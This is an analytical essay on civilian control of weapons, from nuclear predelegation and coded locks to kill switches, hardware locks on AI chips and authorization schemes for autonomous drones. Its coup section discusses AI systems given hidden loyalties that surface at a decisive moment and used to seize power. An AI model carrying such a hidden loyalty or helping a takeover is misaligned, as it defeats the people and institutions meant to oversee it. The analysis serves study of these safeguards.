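Eisenhower began authorising commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons because he doubted that an order could reach his forces in time. In February 1956 he suggested to the National Security Council that a commander whose radar showed enemy bombers about to attack him would use every weapon he had. That April Eisenhower let air defence forces use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking the United States. In 1959 he approved broader instructions, which allowed certain commanders to use nuclear weapons in response to a major attack if they had no time to consult the president or could not reach him. Knight-Boyle found that Eisenhower was closely involved in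 the drafting because he worried about giving the commanders too much freedom.

The authority seems to have spread further down the chain of command than the documents provide for. In the press report *Minor officers 'had N-attack authority'*, Daniel Ellsberg, a former government adviser, recalled a major in South Korea in 1960 who had twelve aircraft, each with a 1.1-megaton bomb, and "felt he could order these planes into action". Ellsberg also said he had seen Eisenhower's written authorization to the Pacific commander. The major's belief does not show that he had this authority, but it was dangerous on an airfield without locks. A coded lock would have stopped him from using the bombs unless the Pacific commander had also passed down the code.

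Kennedy learned of the instructions within days of taking office. On 30 January 1961 Bundy warned him that a subordinate who faced a substantial Russian military action and could not reach him "could start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Kennedy still left the instructions in force. In his review of Schlosser's book, Blair explains that Kennedy was reluctant to overrule a revered general, so he neither signed new letters of authority nor cancelled Eisenhower's. General Power, the SAC commander whose stability had worried General Wade, had no doubt that he could order an attack if he lost contact with Kennedy. Blair also claims that the country came closer to such an attack during the Cuban missile crisis than anyone realized, but his review gives no evidence for this.

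When Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in NATO in June 1962, he was tightening control over lieutenants and allied pilots while leaving a four-star general with permission to start a nuclear war in some circumstances. The two policies are not strictly contradictory, since Kennedy may have trusted a few senior officers more than he trusted the personnel at every airfield. But they show that one can infer little about presidential control from the presence of locks.

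Under Lyndon Johnson, standing orders code-named Furtherance called for a "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States. The response was to be automatic, even if the attack was conventional or came from only one of those countries. In October 1968 every adviser at a White House meeting recommended changing the orders. Johnson agreed, and commanders then had to answer a conventional attack with conventional forces.

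The later history is less clear because much of it is still secret. Blair maintains that every president from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated authority in advance, including Kennedy, whom he counts because Kennedy did not revoke the existing delegation. He also maintains that senior commanders passed the authority on to generals and admirals of about two-star rank. Knight-Boyle writes that what seems to have been the last formal authority, for the defence of North America, ended in 1992. Blair credits Clinton and his defence secretary, William Perry, with ending the practice in about 1993, and says that Perry confirmed this to him. Perry did not become secretary until 1994, so either the date or the title is slightly wrong. Blair and Knight-Boyle may also be describing different commanders.

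### Locks that open without the president

The conditions for using this authority were strict in theory. According to Blair, an identified enemy had to have struck American or allied territory with nuclear weapons, and either communications had to have failed or the leadership had to be unable to act. A general aboard Looking Glass would have had to decide whether these conditions were met, perhaps from a few broken radio links. If he decided they were, he could send the codes, and every lock in the force would open just as it would for the president. One of Blair's former superiors, later SAC's deputy commander, told him that this authority would have covered an all-out attack.

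The lock did not check whether the conditions had been met. A device could perhaps be built to release the codes only after sensors detected nuclear explosions or a loss of contact with Washington, but a fault could be catastrophic, whether it released the codes wrongly or withheld them when they were needed. Eisenhower and his successors relied on the general's judgment instead.

The locks were still useful in such a force because they kept the decision to fire with a limited number of headquarters, when it might otherwise have fallen to a hundred launch centres and many more aircraft. But they moved that power higher within the military and did not give it to civilians. Clinton withdrew the generals' permission but, according to Blair, left the codes where they were. A future president could therefore restore predelegation with a letter, without altering any equipment, and a general who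 acted without permission would face no greater technical barrier than his predecessors had.

### Major Hering's question

In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who had flown rescue helicopters in Vietnam, was training to be a Minuteman launch officer. He asked how he could know that an order to launch had come from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and eventually discharged him. It maintained that a launch officer did not need to know this, but Hering replied that he did, because he was a human being with a conscience. The journalist Ron Rosenbaum later made the case widely known.

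The Air Force had a reason for its position. Blair, who trained at about the same time, had to sign a document saying he was willing to fire without reservation, and his instructors told him that deterrence depended on it. If every crew judged the president's state of mind for itself, civilian control would weaken, because the decision would pass from an elected civilian to a few hundred junior officers.

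But there was hardly any check of the kind Hering had asked about. Authentication could show him at most that the order had come from someone with the right codes. The enabling code would unlock the missiles even if the president was deranged. A crew also could not judge whether the attack was lawful. In his review of Schlosser's book, Blair explains that the order gives the crew the number of a war plan, which they key in, and the missiles select the matching targets from memory. Military lawyers review these plans in advance, as Knight-Boyle reports, but whether a strike is lawful can depend on the circumstances of the war.

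Senior officials shared Hering's worry. That October Kissinger, Schlesinger and two others put American forces on alert worldwide while President Richard Nixon slept, apparently after drinking. Schlesinger also improvised a safeguard against any sudden nuclear order from Nixon by telling the Pentagon to contact him or Kissinger before carrying it out. Blair places this instruction before the alert, though other accounts usually date it to Nixon's last days in office in August 1974.

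It is doubtful whether Schlesinger's instruction would have worked. Formally, military orders run from the president through the secretary of defense to the commanders, as the National Institute for Public Policy (2021) points out, quoting the Joint Chiefs' website, but nuclear orders skip the secretary. Blair attributes this to the law, which allows the president to direct a different route. An officer in the war room would have had to choose between a president who had identified himself correctly and a secretary with no formal part in the decision.

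### Requiring a second official

By the mid-1970s, members of Congress were considering limits on the first use of nuclear weapons, and Miller testified at hearings on the subject. The members knew very little about the existing system. Their own researchers had to rely on published sources and "logical inferences" for *Authority to order the use of nuclear weapons*. Neither chamber's foreign affairs committee returned to the matter for 41 years, until the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2017) held a hearing during Donald Trump's first term.

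The political scientist Richard Betts and the law professor Matthew Waxman, both of Columbia University, made one of the most modest proposals at about that time. Before a first strike, the secretary of defense would confirm that the order really came from the president, and the attorney general would certify that it was legal. The main alternatives, most of which Blair describes, go further:

| Proposal | Who must agree | When |
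| --- | --- | --- |
| Betts and Waxman | The secretary of defense and the attorney general, on authenticity and legality | First use |
| Bill by Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu | Congress, through a declaration of war | First use |
| Bill by Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Adam Smith | Nobody; the United States would declare that it will not strike first | First use |
| Blair | A group of senior legislators, then the secretary of defense and the attorney general | First use |
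| Lisbeth Gronlund, David Wright and Steve Fetter | The next two people in line for the presidency | Any use |

The most obvious objection is speed. If missiles are on their way, the president may have about six minutes to decide, and finding the attorney general could take that long. This is a strong objection to requiring a second official for retaliation, although Gronlund and her colleagues would let the president decide alone if the war room could not reach the others. It is a much weaker objection to the other proposals, because a president considering a first strike usually has time to make two telephone calls.

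However, the distinction between first use and retaliation fails if the warning is false. The president would believe he was retaliating when he was in fact striking first, and no second official would have to agree. Blair would address this by giving up the option to launch on warning altogether, a far larger change than requiring a second official's approval.

Others object that limits would weaken deterrence. In the interview *Q&A* (Jacobson, 2018), Blair says that even some Democrats saw a benefit in keeping enemies unsure when the United States might use nuclear weapons. Requiring a declaration of war would remove much of that uncertainty, but requiring certification by two cabinet members would remove very little, since the president appoints them both. For the same reason, certification is a weak check on a determined president, who could dismiss a secretary who refused. But the dismissal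 would take time and alert other people, which might be enough to stop an order given in a rage.

The constitutional dispute is older than any of these bills. The Federation of American Scientists (1986) reported a debate about a proposed ban on first use that a congressional committee could lift. Professor Allan Ides considered it constitutional, but Professor John Norton Moore thought it interfered with the president's powers as commander in chief and doubted that Congress could impose even the ban. Waxman told Blair that strong arguments support Congress's power to restrict first use, but that the Justice Department would probably disagree and the courts do not settle such questions. A president might also sign the law and reserve the right to ignore it. *Nuclear Command and Statutory Control* (Rudesill, 2021) nevertheless makes the case for a "Nuclear Forces Control Act".

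None of these schemes would physically restrain a president unless somebody also moved the codes. If the war room can still format and send a complete order by itself, the rule requiring the attorney general's certificate depends on the officers there to enforce it. Blair saw this and proposed routing first-use orders through senior officials and their command posts, who could intercept an unlawful order before it reached the crews. A stricter version would give the second official part of the enabling code. But the same code unlocks the weapon for both a first strike and retaliation, so a copy of the official's part would have to be kept elsewhere in case he was killed, and whoever held it could help the president bypass him.

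Congress had enacted none of this by September 2025, when Knight-Boyle wrote that the president could order a nuclear attack even if every adviser in the room objected. The Department of Defense had reaffirmed the president's sole authority in November 2024, a year after a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans said this authority made them uncomfortable.

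## Remote locks for conventional and autonomous weapons

Armies have put very few coded locks on ordinary weapons. Most people who proposed them were worried about thieves, enemies and unreliable allies, and much less about a country's own commanders. The best-known proposal followed the fall of Mosul in June 2014, when the Iraqi army fled and left its American equipment behind. By some accounts the Islamic State (ISIS) captured three divisions' worth of Humvees, helicopters, tanks and anti-aircraft missiles, according to Johnson and Alluri (2015), in *Should weapons have a kill switch?*

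### Zittrain's tanks

Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard professor who studies the internet, asked why an army could not switch off a stolen tank the way people switch off a stolen phone. In *The Case for Kill Switches in Military Weaponry*, Zittrain (2014) pointed out that such a switch had reduced iPhone thefts and suggested that engineers could build military versions with basic signature and authentication technology.

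The simplest proposal for a remote lock appears in Slashdot's *Could Tech Have Stopped ISIS From Using Our Own Heavy Weapons*, a summary that Zittrain seems to have written himself. Tanks don't even have an ignition key. He proposed that a tank require a new code every six months or so, digitally signed by the country that owned it. A soldier would type in the code, or the tank would receive it by satellite. Zittrain compared this to the remote authentication that nuclear weapons already require.

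The phone switch and the renewal code fail in opposite ways. The phone switch works only if a message reaches the weapon, so a captor can defeat it by jamming the signal or removing the antenna. With a renewal code, the tank stops if no message arrives, so a captor needs a valid code to keep using it. But a loyal unit that loses contact with home will also lose the use of its tanks when the code runs out, which can take up to six months, so the always/never dilemma remains.

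The delay also helps the captor. If a tank is equally likely to be captured at any point in its six-month period, it will run for another three months on average. A monthly code would cut this to about two weeks, but the army would have to deliver six times as many codes. The captor could not forge a new code from the public key inside the tank, but he could probably replace the part that checks the codes, since a tank has no equivalent of the protective skin of a modern nuclear weapon.

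In *Should Tanks Be More Like iPhones?*, Popular Science asked Zittrain how remote locks would communicate on battlefields, which have few phone towers. He replied that some equipment, such as remotely piloted drones, already depends on a base thousands of miles away, and that the technology for directing drones securely might be usable for the locks. This answer suits drones, but a tank would need a new radio link, which an enemy could attack.

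Zittrain also considered who should control the switch. If Iraq had held the codes, it could have stopped renewing them after Mosul fell. *The Case for Kill Switches in Military Weaponry* describes a more radical version in which the supplying government keeps the switch and weapons become "a service rather than a product". Many buyers would go elsewhere, though some might find only the United States willing to sell to them. He also imagined giving the switch to the UN Security Council, where a veto would usually prevent its use.

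He described himself as sceptical of kill switches in general. In the conclusion of the article, on Scientific American's website, he warned that governments might transfer more weapons if they believed they could disable them later, which would leave the world worse off if the switches then became easy to bypass.

### Locks on shoulder-fired missiles

The case for locking a conventional weapon is probably strongest for portable anti-aircraft missiles, because one person can carry one and use it to bring down an airliner. The Small Arms Survey, a research organization in Geneva, defines a "technical-use control" for these missiles as a device that prevents or limits a launch because of the time, the place or a lack of authorization.

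Of the three kinds of control, only authorization requires someone to keep a code and send it after the sale. A missile that expires or works only in a certain region needs no further messages from the supplier. Because a gunner may have only seconds to fire at a passing aircraft, he would have to unlock the missile beforehand. A coded lock would therefore protect missiles in storage much better than those already with a unit at the front.

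Armed groups get missiles from governments as well as by theft. Governments have historically been a major source, and perhaps the largest, according to an analysis published by SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. A government that wanted to arm a group could hand over the code with the missile. Only a control that the original supplier kept, or an expiry date that nobody could extend, would restrain such a government.

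Small Arms Survey's *MANPADS Proliferation Reduction by Design* concluded that no portable missile yet seemed to have secure controls of this kind, possibly because people thought them technically infeasible. (MANPADS are man-portable air defence systems.) There now appears to be at least one exception. The War Zone's *Poland Sold Shoulder-Fired Anti-Aircraft Missiles With Coded Locks To Prevent Unauthorized Use* reports confirmation that the Grom missiles Poland sold to Georgia had some kind of coded lock, and mentions reports of control technology for a newer Polish missile, the Piorun.

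The two accounts may be compatible, because the Small Arms Survey wrote of "secure" controls and a coded lock can be easy to defeat. Without knowing how the Grom's lock worked or who had the codes, we cannot judge how well it would have resisted a captor. The War Zone compares another proposed technology with American PALs, but says it is unclear whether anyone has put it into use.

### Could Washington disable an ally's F-35?

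In early 2025, people in several allied countries began to ask whether the United States could switch off the F-35 fighters it had sold them. The idea seems to have started as a rumour on social media during tension between Washington and its allies. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that two allies had publicly said they were reconsidering their future fighter purchases.

On 18 March the Pentagon office that runs the F-35 programme replied, "There is no kill switch." *There Is No Kill Switch*, a page on the website of the aircraft's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, quotes the statement. The office said established agreements gave every operator what it needed to maintain and fly its aircraft. Lockheed Martin added that it delivered all the infrastructure and data required for this.

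The Pentagon and the manufacturer have an interest in selling the aircraft, so their denials are not conclusive. But nobody has produced good evidence of a switch, and the United States has a simpler way to ground the jets. The War Zone's *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* argues that a fleet would soon become unusable without the maintenance, spare parts and computer networks that the United States controls. In an interview in Fortune's *Trump's trade war could claim a new victim* (2025), a critic named Wheeler said that a whole fleet might also become unfit for combat if Washington delayed upgrades during a quarrel.

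This dependence gives Washington a good deal of influence, but cutting off support takes effect gradually, whereas a PAL blocks the first unauthorized use. An ally could still fly the jets it had ready on the day support ended, and could keep some of them going for a while by taking parts from others. Over time it would lose the ability to fly any sorties, including those the United States might want it to fly.

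The evidence for remote control of exported weapons therefore varies a great deal:

| Weapon | Reported means of control | State of the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| F-35 | American parts, upgrades and computer networks | Well documented |
| F-35 | A switch that disables the aircraft remotely | Rumoured, and denied by the Pentagon |
| Pakistani F-16 | A system to ground the aircraft or disable some functions | Long-standing reports, according to The War Zone |
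| Grom missile sold to Georgia | A coded lock | Confirmed, but with few details |
| Argentina's Exocet missiles in the 1982 Falklands war | Disabling codes that Britain obtained from France | A story that Zittrain repeated as "reportedly" true |

### What the American rules require

An autonomous weapon already contains the computer that a renewal code or an authorization lock would need. The main American rules for such weapons are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The department replaced it with *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* in January 2023. President Donald Trump ordered another revision in June 2026, so the 2023 text may no longer be in force.

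The 2023 directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but its glossary doesn't define "appropriate". A commander could presumably exercise this judgment by choosing the area and type of target in advance, without approving each shot. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a coded authorization before anyone can activate one.

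Several other provisions resemble parts of a lock:

- **Limits on an attack.** A weapon must complete its attack within a time and area that match what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask the operator for further input.
- **Deactivation.** Trained operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The department's ethical principles also call for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.
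- **Tampering.** Hardware and software must have protection suited to the consequences of an unintended attack or of interference by unauthorized people.

The first provision is the closest to Zittrain's expiring code, because the weapon has to stop even if it has lost contact with its operator. Remote deactivation works only while the operator can still reach the weapon. Both provisions take effect after activation, whereas a PAL acts before it. The directive does not require the person who activates the weapon to obtain a number from someone else.

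The directive also deals mainly with accidents and outsiders. It defines an "unintended engagement" as force against people or objects that "commanders or operators did not intend" to be targets of American military operations. If a colonel deliberately sends a swarm of drones against the wrong people, the weapons have worked as their commander intended. He would be breaking other rules, including the law of war, but the design features in the directive are unlikely to stop him.

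Civilians have more say before a weapon enters service. Two civilian under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. This lets civilians reject a design, but they approve a type of weapon, and each use doesn't require their approval.

This review does not apply to semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected, or to some supervised systems that defend ships, bases and vehicles against incoming attacks. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review "in cases of urgent military need".

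Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks, and said it had not radically changed the 2012 policy. As a form of civilian control, the directive seems weakest on who can use a working weapon without permission, the question that mattered most for nuclear weapons. But it was written for a much wider range of weapons, including defences that must fire within seconds, and requiring a code from Washington would make many of those useless. The directive's definition of failure reflects this tension, stating that reducing the danger does not mean "never engaging targets".

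Before fielding a weapon, the department must show that it can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. This requirement could make a software lock harder to protect, because an insider who could change the software that quickly might also be able to remove the lock.

### The changes of 2026

In 2026 the Pentagon's plans for autonomy went further than this directive. In April it revised its doctrine on choosing targets, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes humans initiating actions today and AI initiating them "with human monitoring" in future systems. It adds that the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

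A Pentagon official responded that a human is always involved in critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This describes present systems, so it doesn't contradict a chapter about the future. The doctrine acknowledges that relying on AI alone would raise "serious moral and legal dilemmas".

On 5 June Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews after that. The new version must "respect the chain of command". The memorandum also calls for AI that is "controllable", which it defines as allowing people to monitor a system and take corrective action. That definition covers stopping a weapon that has gone wrong but does not require anyone's permission to start one.

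A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth, worried that a hurried revision might shorten testing or limit the ability of commanders and operators to exercise human judgment (Gallego, 2026). NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that the directive, previously rather obscure, was by then at the centre of a debate in Washington about whether the military had enough safeguards for using AI.

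### Suppliers who want to hold something back

The memorandum was also aimed at the companies that supply the AI. In February 2026 the Pentagon had quarrelled with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, over how the military could use them. The Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and argued that current AI was not reliable enough for such weapons. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

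In the memorandum, Trump told agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system that the military depends on, disable or degrade it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies, but they can grant exceptions of up to a year.

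Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, interprets this as an order to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The text is a little less direct and refers to a company's "capability" to prevent use. A company clearly has that capability if it trains the model to refuse certain requests, or if it runs the model on its own computers and can cut off access. A limit written into the contract, which the company would have to enforce in court, is a more doubtful case.

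The government has a reasonable case for this policy. A company that could switch off a weapon during a war would have a kind of veto over an elected government, and its staff or an enemy might misuse the switch. American officials wanted to avoid the dependence that F-35 buyers had complained about a year earlier. The counterargument is that a supplier's limits may be one of the few outside checks on a government that wants to use AI unlawfully. EPIC, a civil liberties group, said in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum only "pays lip service" to protecting constitutional rights.

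The memorandum would not prevent the government from installing its own authorization locks. The company that built the locks would have to give up every means of operating them, including any hidden maintenance access. Civilian officials could then hold the codes. Nuclear weapons already work roughly this way, since the laboratories design the locks but military command posts hold the codes.

Written principles alone may not restrain these programmes. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending for Congress, reported on ten military AI projects, including some that identify targets automatically. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) summarises the GAO's survey of ten officials. Four said that their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible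 AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten is a small sample of more than 300. But the office that teaches these principles had filled only three of its ten authorized posts by February, and the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest. An agency in this position might find it hard to manage codes for thousands of weapons, which takes far more people than writing guidelines.

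### A tamper-resistant record of human control

The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a different use for secure hardware in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). They wanted a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons but still allow remotely controlled ones. The two can look identical from outside, and a country could turn one into the other by changing the software. They therefore suggested that each country keep evidence that a person had controlled every attack.

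In outline, it would work as follows:

1. A sealed recorder stores what the operator saw and the commands he gave before the weapon fired.
2. The recorder computes a "hash", a short number that acts as a fingerprint of the record. Changing the record even slightly would produce a different hash.
3. The country keeps the record secret but commits itself to the hash at the time, for instance by giving it to a treaty organization.
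4. If someone later suspects that a weapon acted autonomously, inspectors ask for the record of that attack. They compute its hash again and compare it with the one they already have.

This lets a country prove its case about one disputed attack without revealing the rest of its operations. It also makes it hard to invent an operator afterwards. It is less effective against a country that prepares a false record in advance, perhaps by having a soldier press a button that does nothing, so the recorder needs protection against tampering.

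The scheme resembles an aircraft's flight recorder more than a PAL. It has no lock or enabling code, so a commander who is willing to be caught can still fire. It would support civilian control by discouraging officers who expect to answer for their actions later, but would do little to discourage those trying to overthrow the government that would judge them. The scheme also needed a treaty that did not exist, and it remained a paper design.

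### Locks on AI chips

More recent proposals would put locks on the chips that train and run large AI models, mainly to enforce export controls or international agreements about AI. Civilian control of a country's own weapons would be at most a side benefit.

In January 2024 Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers set out the general idea in *Secure, Governable Chips*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They argued that many chips already have much of what is needed, such as features that check whether software carries a valid signature. These features would have to be much stronger, because a foreign government that owned the chip could attack it at leisure in a laboratory.

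*Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a RAND report by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues published the same month, examined two mechanisms. One, called "fixed set", would let a chip connect at high speed only to a predetermined group of other chips. People could use small numbers of chips freely but could not combine them into a supercomputer for training the largest models.

The other, "offline licensing", closely resembles Zittrain's renewal code for tanks. A regulator or the manufacturer signs a licence that allows a particular chip a limited amount of use. The chip checks the signature, tracks its own use, and stops or slows down when the allowance runs out. The owner must then request another licence. The chip needs no permanent internet connection, and a smuggler who steals it can use only what remains of the current licence.

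In this scheme the chip is locked and the regulator or manufacturer has the key. If the American military depended on such chips and the manufacturer issued the licences, this would presumably conflict with the memorandum of June 2026. It would be acceptable if the government issued its own licences, though the military would then worry about renewing them during a war, as SAC worried about codes for Minuteman.

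In 2025, James Petrie and colleagues described a more general device in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a series of papers. A secure processor sits beside the AI chip and can read the data and instructions that pass through the chip. It checks whether the chip's work follows a set of rules, and blocks the work if it doesn't. A protective enclosure surrounds the processor and the chip, and can disable both if someone tries to break in. The rules can change later, but only through a procedure fixed in advance, which might require signatures from several governments.

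The enclosure is much like the protective skin around the newest PALs, and the requirement for several signatures resembles a code split between two custodians. The comparison is limited, though, because a PAL only has to recognize a number, while this processor would have the much harder task of working out what a large and possibly disguised computation is for. Nobody had built a complete version when the papers came out.

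Another limitation is that the proposals mostly concern expensive processors in data centres, which a government might count and inspect. A small attack drone can run its targeting software on a cheap chip of the sort found in consumer devices. Locking those processors in data centres might prevent someone from training a new model for the drone, but it would not affect a drone that already carried one.

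### Spreading control to prevent a coup

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organization, examines the danger of a country's own leaders or officers misusing AI. They note that people who seize power by force have always needed many others to cooperate. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can refuse to carry out orders. If AI systems replace enough of these people, a small group could seize power without their cooperation.

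The paper describes three ways this might happen. A head of state could insist on military systems that obey him personally. Someone who works on the systems could give them a hidden loyalty that would show only at the decisive moment. Or a few people could get exclusive access to AI far more capable than anyone else's and use it to plan a takeover.

Recommendations for preventing coups that use military AI include spreading control of these systems among several people, buying them from more than one supplier, inspecting them for hidden loyalties, and designing them to refuse to help with a coup. The aim is to stop one person from commanding most of a country's force. These recommendations are rules and design principles, not a finished device. An authorization lock that required codes from two separate institutions would be one way to spread control through hardware.

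These measures protect against different people. Buying from several suppliers helps if one of them has planted a hidden loyalty, since its systems would be only part of the force, but not against a president or general who can legitimately give orders to the whole force. Trump's memorandum also calls for multiple suppliers, but mainly to keep the military from depending on any one company.

Designing systems to refuse unlawful orders would guard more directly against a president or general who gives them. But the machine would have to determine whether an order was lawful, sometimes in a crisis when courts and legislators disagreed about who was in charge. A mistaken refusal could leave a legitimate government undefended. Splitting the codes among several people avoids this problem by leaving the judgment to them, but it works only if they are independent of each other.

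The United States is moving towards a single command for its autonomous weapons. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth created Project Agincourt to prepare an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. A four-star officer, subject to Senate confirmation, would lead the command. The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a similar command in its defence bill. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the project's leaders had set near-term deadlines by early December.

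A single command would put a great many weapons under one officer, as SAC did under General Power. If the command also held every code for its own weapons, the locks would restrain its crews but would not stop its commander from using the weapons. Even so, a single command would not necessarily make a coup easier, and it may look after its equipment better than many scattered units would.

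## Whether the nuclear model fits autonomous weapons

An autonomous warfare command that copied the nuclear locks would be fitting them to weapons that are used very differently from nuclear bombs. A nuclear bomb may sit in a guarded vault for decades without ever being used. Drones may fly every day, select their own targets and fall into enemy hands by the dozen. Some of these differences only make a lock harder to manage, but others mean that unlocking a drone determines much less about how it will be used than unlocking a bomb does.

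### One order, many attacks

When a crew unlocks a nuclear weapon, someone has usually chosen the target already, and the weapon explodes once. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Nuclear Command and Control* gives the American rule for detonation as "authorization, environment, intent". The president must have authorized the weapon's use, its sensors must have registered the right conditions (such as those of a real flight), and the officer in charge of the aircraft or ship must have given an unambiguous command.

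An autonomous weapon could meet all three conditions at launch and still attack something nobody had in mind, because its software selects the target afterwards. How much this matters depends on the design. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, distinguishes single-use munitions from drones that return to base. The Harpy, a munition that circles over a wide area looking for radars, makes one attack per launch, so it is fairly close to the nuclear case. A reusable drone that hunted radars could attack once for each missile it carried, all on a single authorization.

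Small error rates also add up when a weapon makes many decisions. Scharre imagines tests that show a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack on friendly forces. In a campaign with millions of encounters with friendly forces, that rate could lead to hundreds of such attacks. An authorization lock would not prevent any of them, since every weapon involved would have had permission to fire.

Armies already give soldiers standing permissions to fire at three levels, and *Machines Under Command*, an opinion article in The American Mind, proposes using the same levels for autonomous weapons. Under "weapons hold", a unit fires only in self-defence or on a specific order. Under "weapons tight", it may attack anything it has positively identified as hostile, and under "weapons free", anything it has not identified as friendly. The article would allow the looser levels against warships in the Taiwan Strait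 but require a human decision for each attack in a crowded city.

This is a useful guide to what an authorization would have to contain, because a simple unlocking code would not specify which level applied. However, the proposal lets military commanders choose the level. Civilians who wanted more control could keep "weapons free" for themselves and let commanders set the other two.

### Cheap weapons in enemy hands

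The Pentagon's Replicator programme set out to deploy thousands of autonomous drones at a fraction of the cost of traditional aircraft, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). Large numbers alone don't rule out locks, since the United States once had about 7,000 nuclear weapons in Europe. But those weapons stayed in storage for years, while an army may use up its drones in days and would have to issue keys for their replacements just as quickly.

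Nuclear locks are also designed with a care that would be hard to afford for a cheap drone. Anderson describes a control device, carried on airborne command posts, that would blow itself up to protect its codes. Tests showed that chip fragments a millimetre across survived the explosion, so programmers split the secret material into two parts and stored them more than a millimetre apart. Nuclear weapon designers also assume that a renegade government would sacrifice several stolen bombs to get one working. An enemy who collects crashed drones from a battlefield can experiment on far more samples at hardly any cost.

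The captor also has less need to defeat the lock on a small drone, because he can replace the warhead with an ordinary explosive, whereas he couldn't replace the plutonium in a nuclear bomb. The lock is therefore better at restraining the army that owns the drone than at making the drone useless to a captor. A large armed drone or a missile battery is more like a nuclear weapon in this respect, because it has expensive parts that a captor would struggle to replace.

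Shared software is a further weakness. Scharre warns that a flaw in one autonomous weapon probably exists in every other weapon of the same type, so many could fail together. The same is true of a flaw in the lock. An enemy who has to solder a wire to bypass the lock must open each drone, but one who finds a software flaw may be able to use it on all of them. Shared software also has an advantage, since an army can replace the keys in a whole force with one update.

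### Where the lock could go

Designers could put the lock in the warhead, in the order that sends the weapon out, or in the computer that runs its targeting model:

| Place | What the lock would stop | What it would not stop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The warhead's arming circuit | An unauthorized crew or faulty software setting off the warhead before its release | Attacks on the wrong targets after release, a captor with his own explosive, or a drone that simply rams something |
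| A signed mission order with limits of time and area | Missions without an order, reuse of an old order, and attacks outside the limits | Wrong or unlawful attacks within the limits, or someone who can alter the part that checks the order |
| The computer running the model | Use of the targeting model on that computer without a current licence | A human pilot flying the drone by remote control, or a copy of the model on an unlocked computer |

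The arming circuit is the closest equivalent to a PAL. As long as its switch stays open, the warhead is inert, whatever target the software has selected. On a crewed ship or base, people can also disconnect the weapon, which is a cruder safeguard. When an American Patriot battery shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, its operators could reach the system and disable it before it hit any more (Defense One, 2015), but nobody can do that to a drone a hundred miles away.

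A signed mission order would do more than a coded lock, because it could state which drones may attack, where, between what times, and what kinds of target. An official would sign the order digitally. A captured drone would not help the enemy forge orders, because it would hold only the public key.

The signature has to cover the whole order. Anderson shows why with a toy code in which a commander sends a three-digit number. An even number means "attack Russia", an odd one means "attack China", and the order is genuine if dividing it by 337 leaves a remainder of 12. An enemy who doesn't know the secret remainder has a 1 in 337 chance of guessing a valid number. But if he intercepts the order 12, he can add 337 and send 349, which passes the check and changes the target from Russia to China. An authorization code sent separately from the target list could have a similar weakness.

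American policy already limits attacks by time and area, though it doesn't require a signed order. Scharre (2023) noted that the limit on area was new in that year's version of Directive 3000.09, and that the department had softened its general standard from "ensure" to "provide sufficient confidence". A lock could make these limits harder to ignore if the weapon can correctly determine the time and its own position. False navigation signals from an enemy might make a forbidden target appear to be inside the permitted area.

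Locking the computer suits drones least well. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences that ration a chip's computing. The amount of computing a drone uses is a poor measure of the harm it does, since it might search for hours without firing or destroy a bus in its first minute. The same chip may also keep the drone aloft, so the drone could crash if the licence ran out in mid-air and the chip shut down.

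Such a lock makes more sense for a large model in a data centre that plans missions for many drones. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that secure hardware could also verify or restrict a chip's approximate location. An approximate location might show whether a processor had left the country, but it would probably be too imprecise to keep a drone out of a particular street.

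### Keeping the model away from the lock

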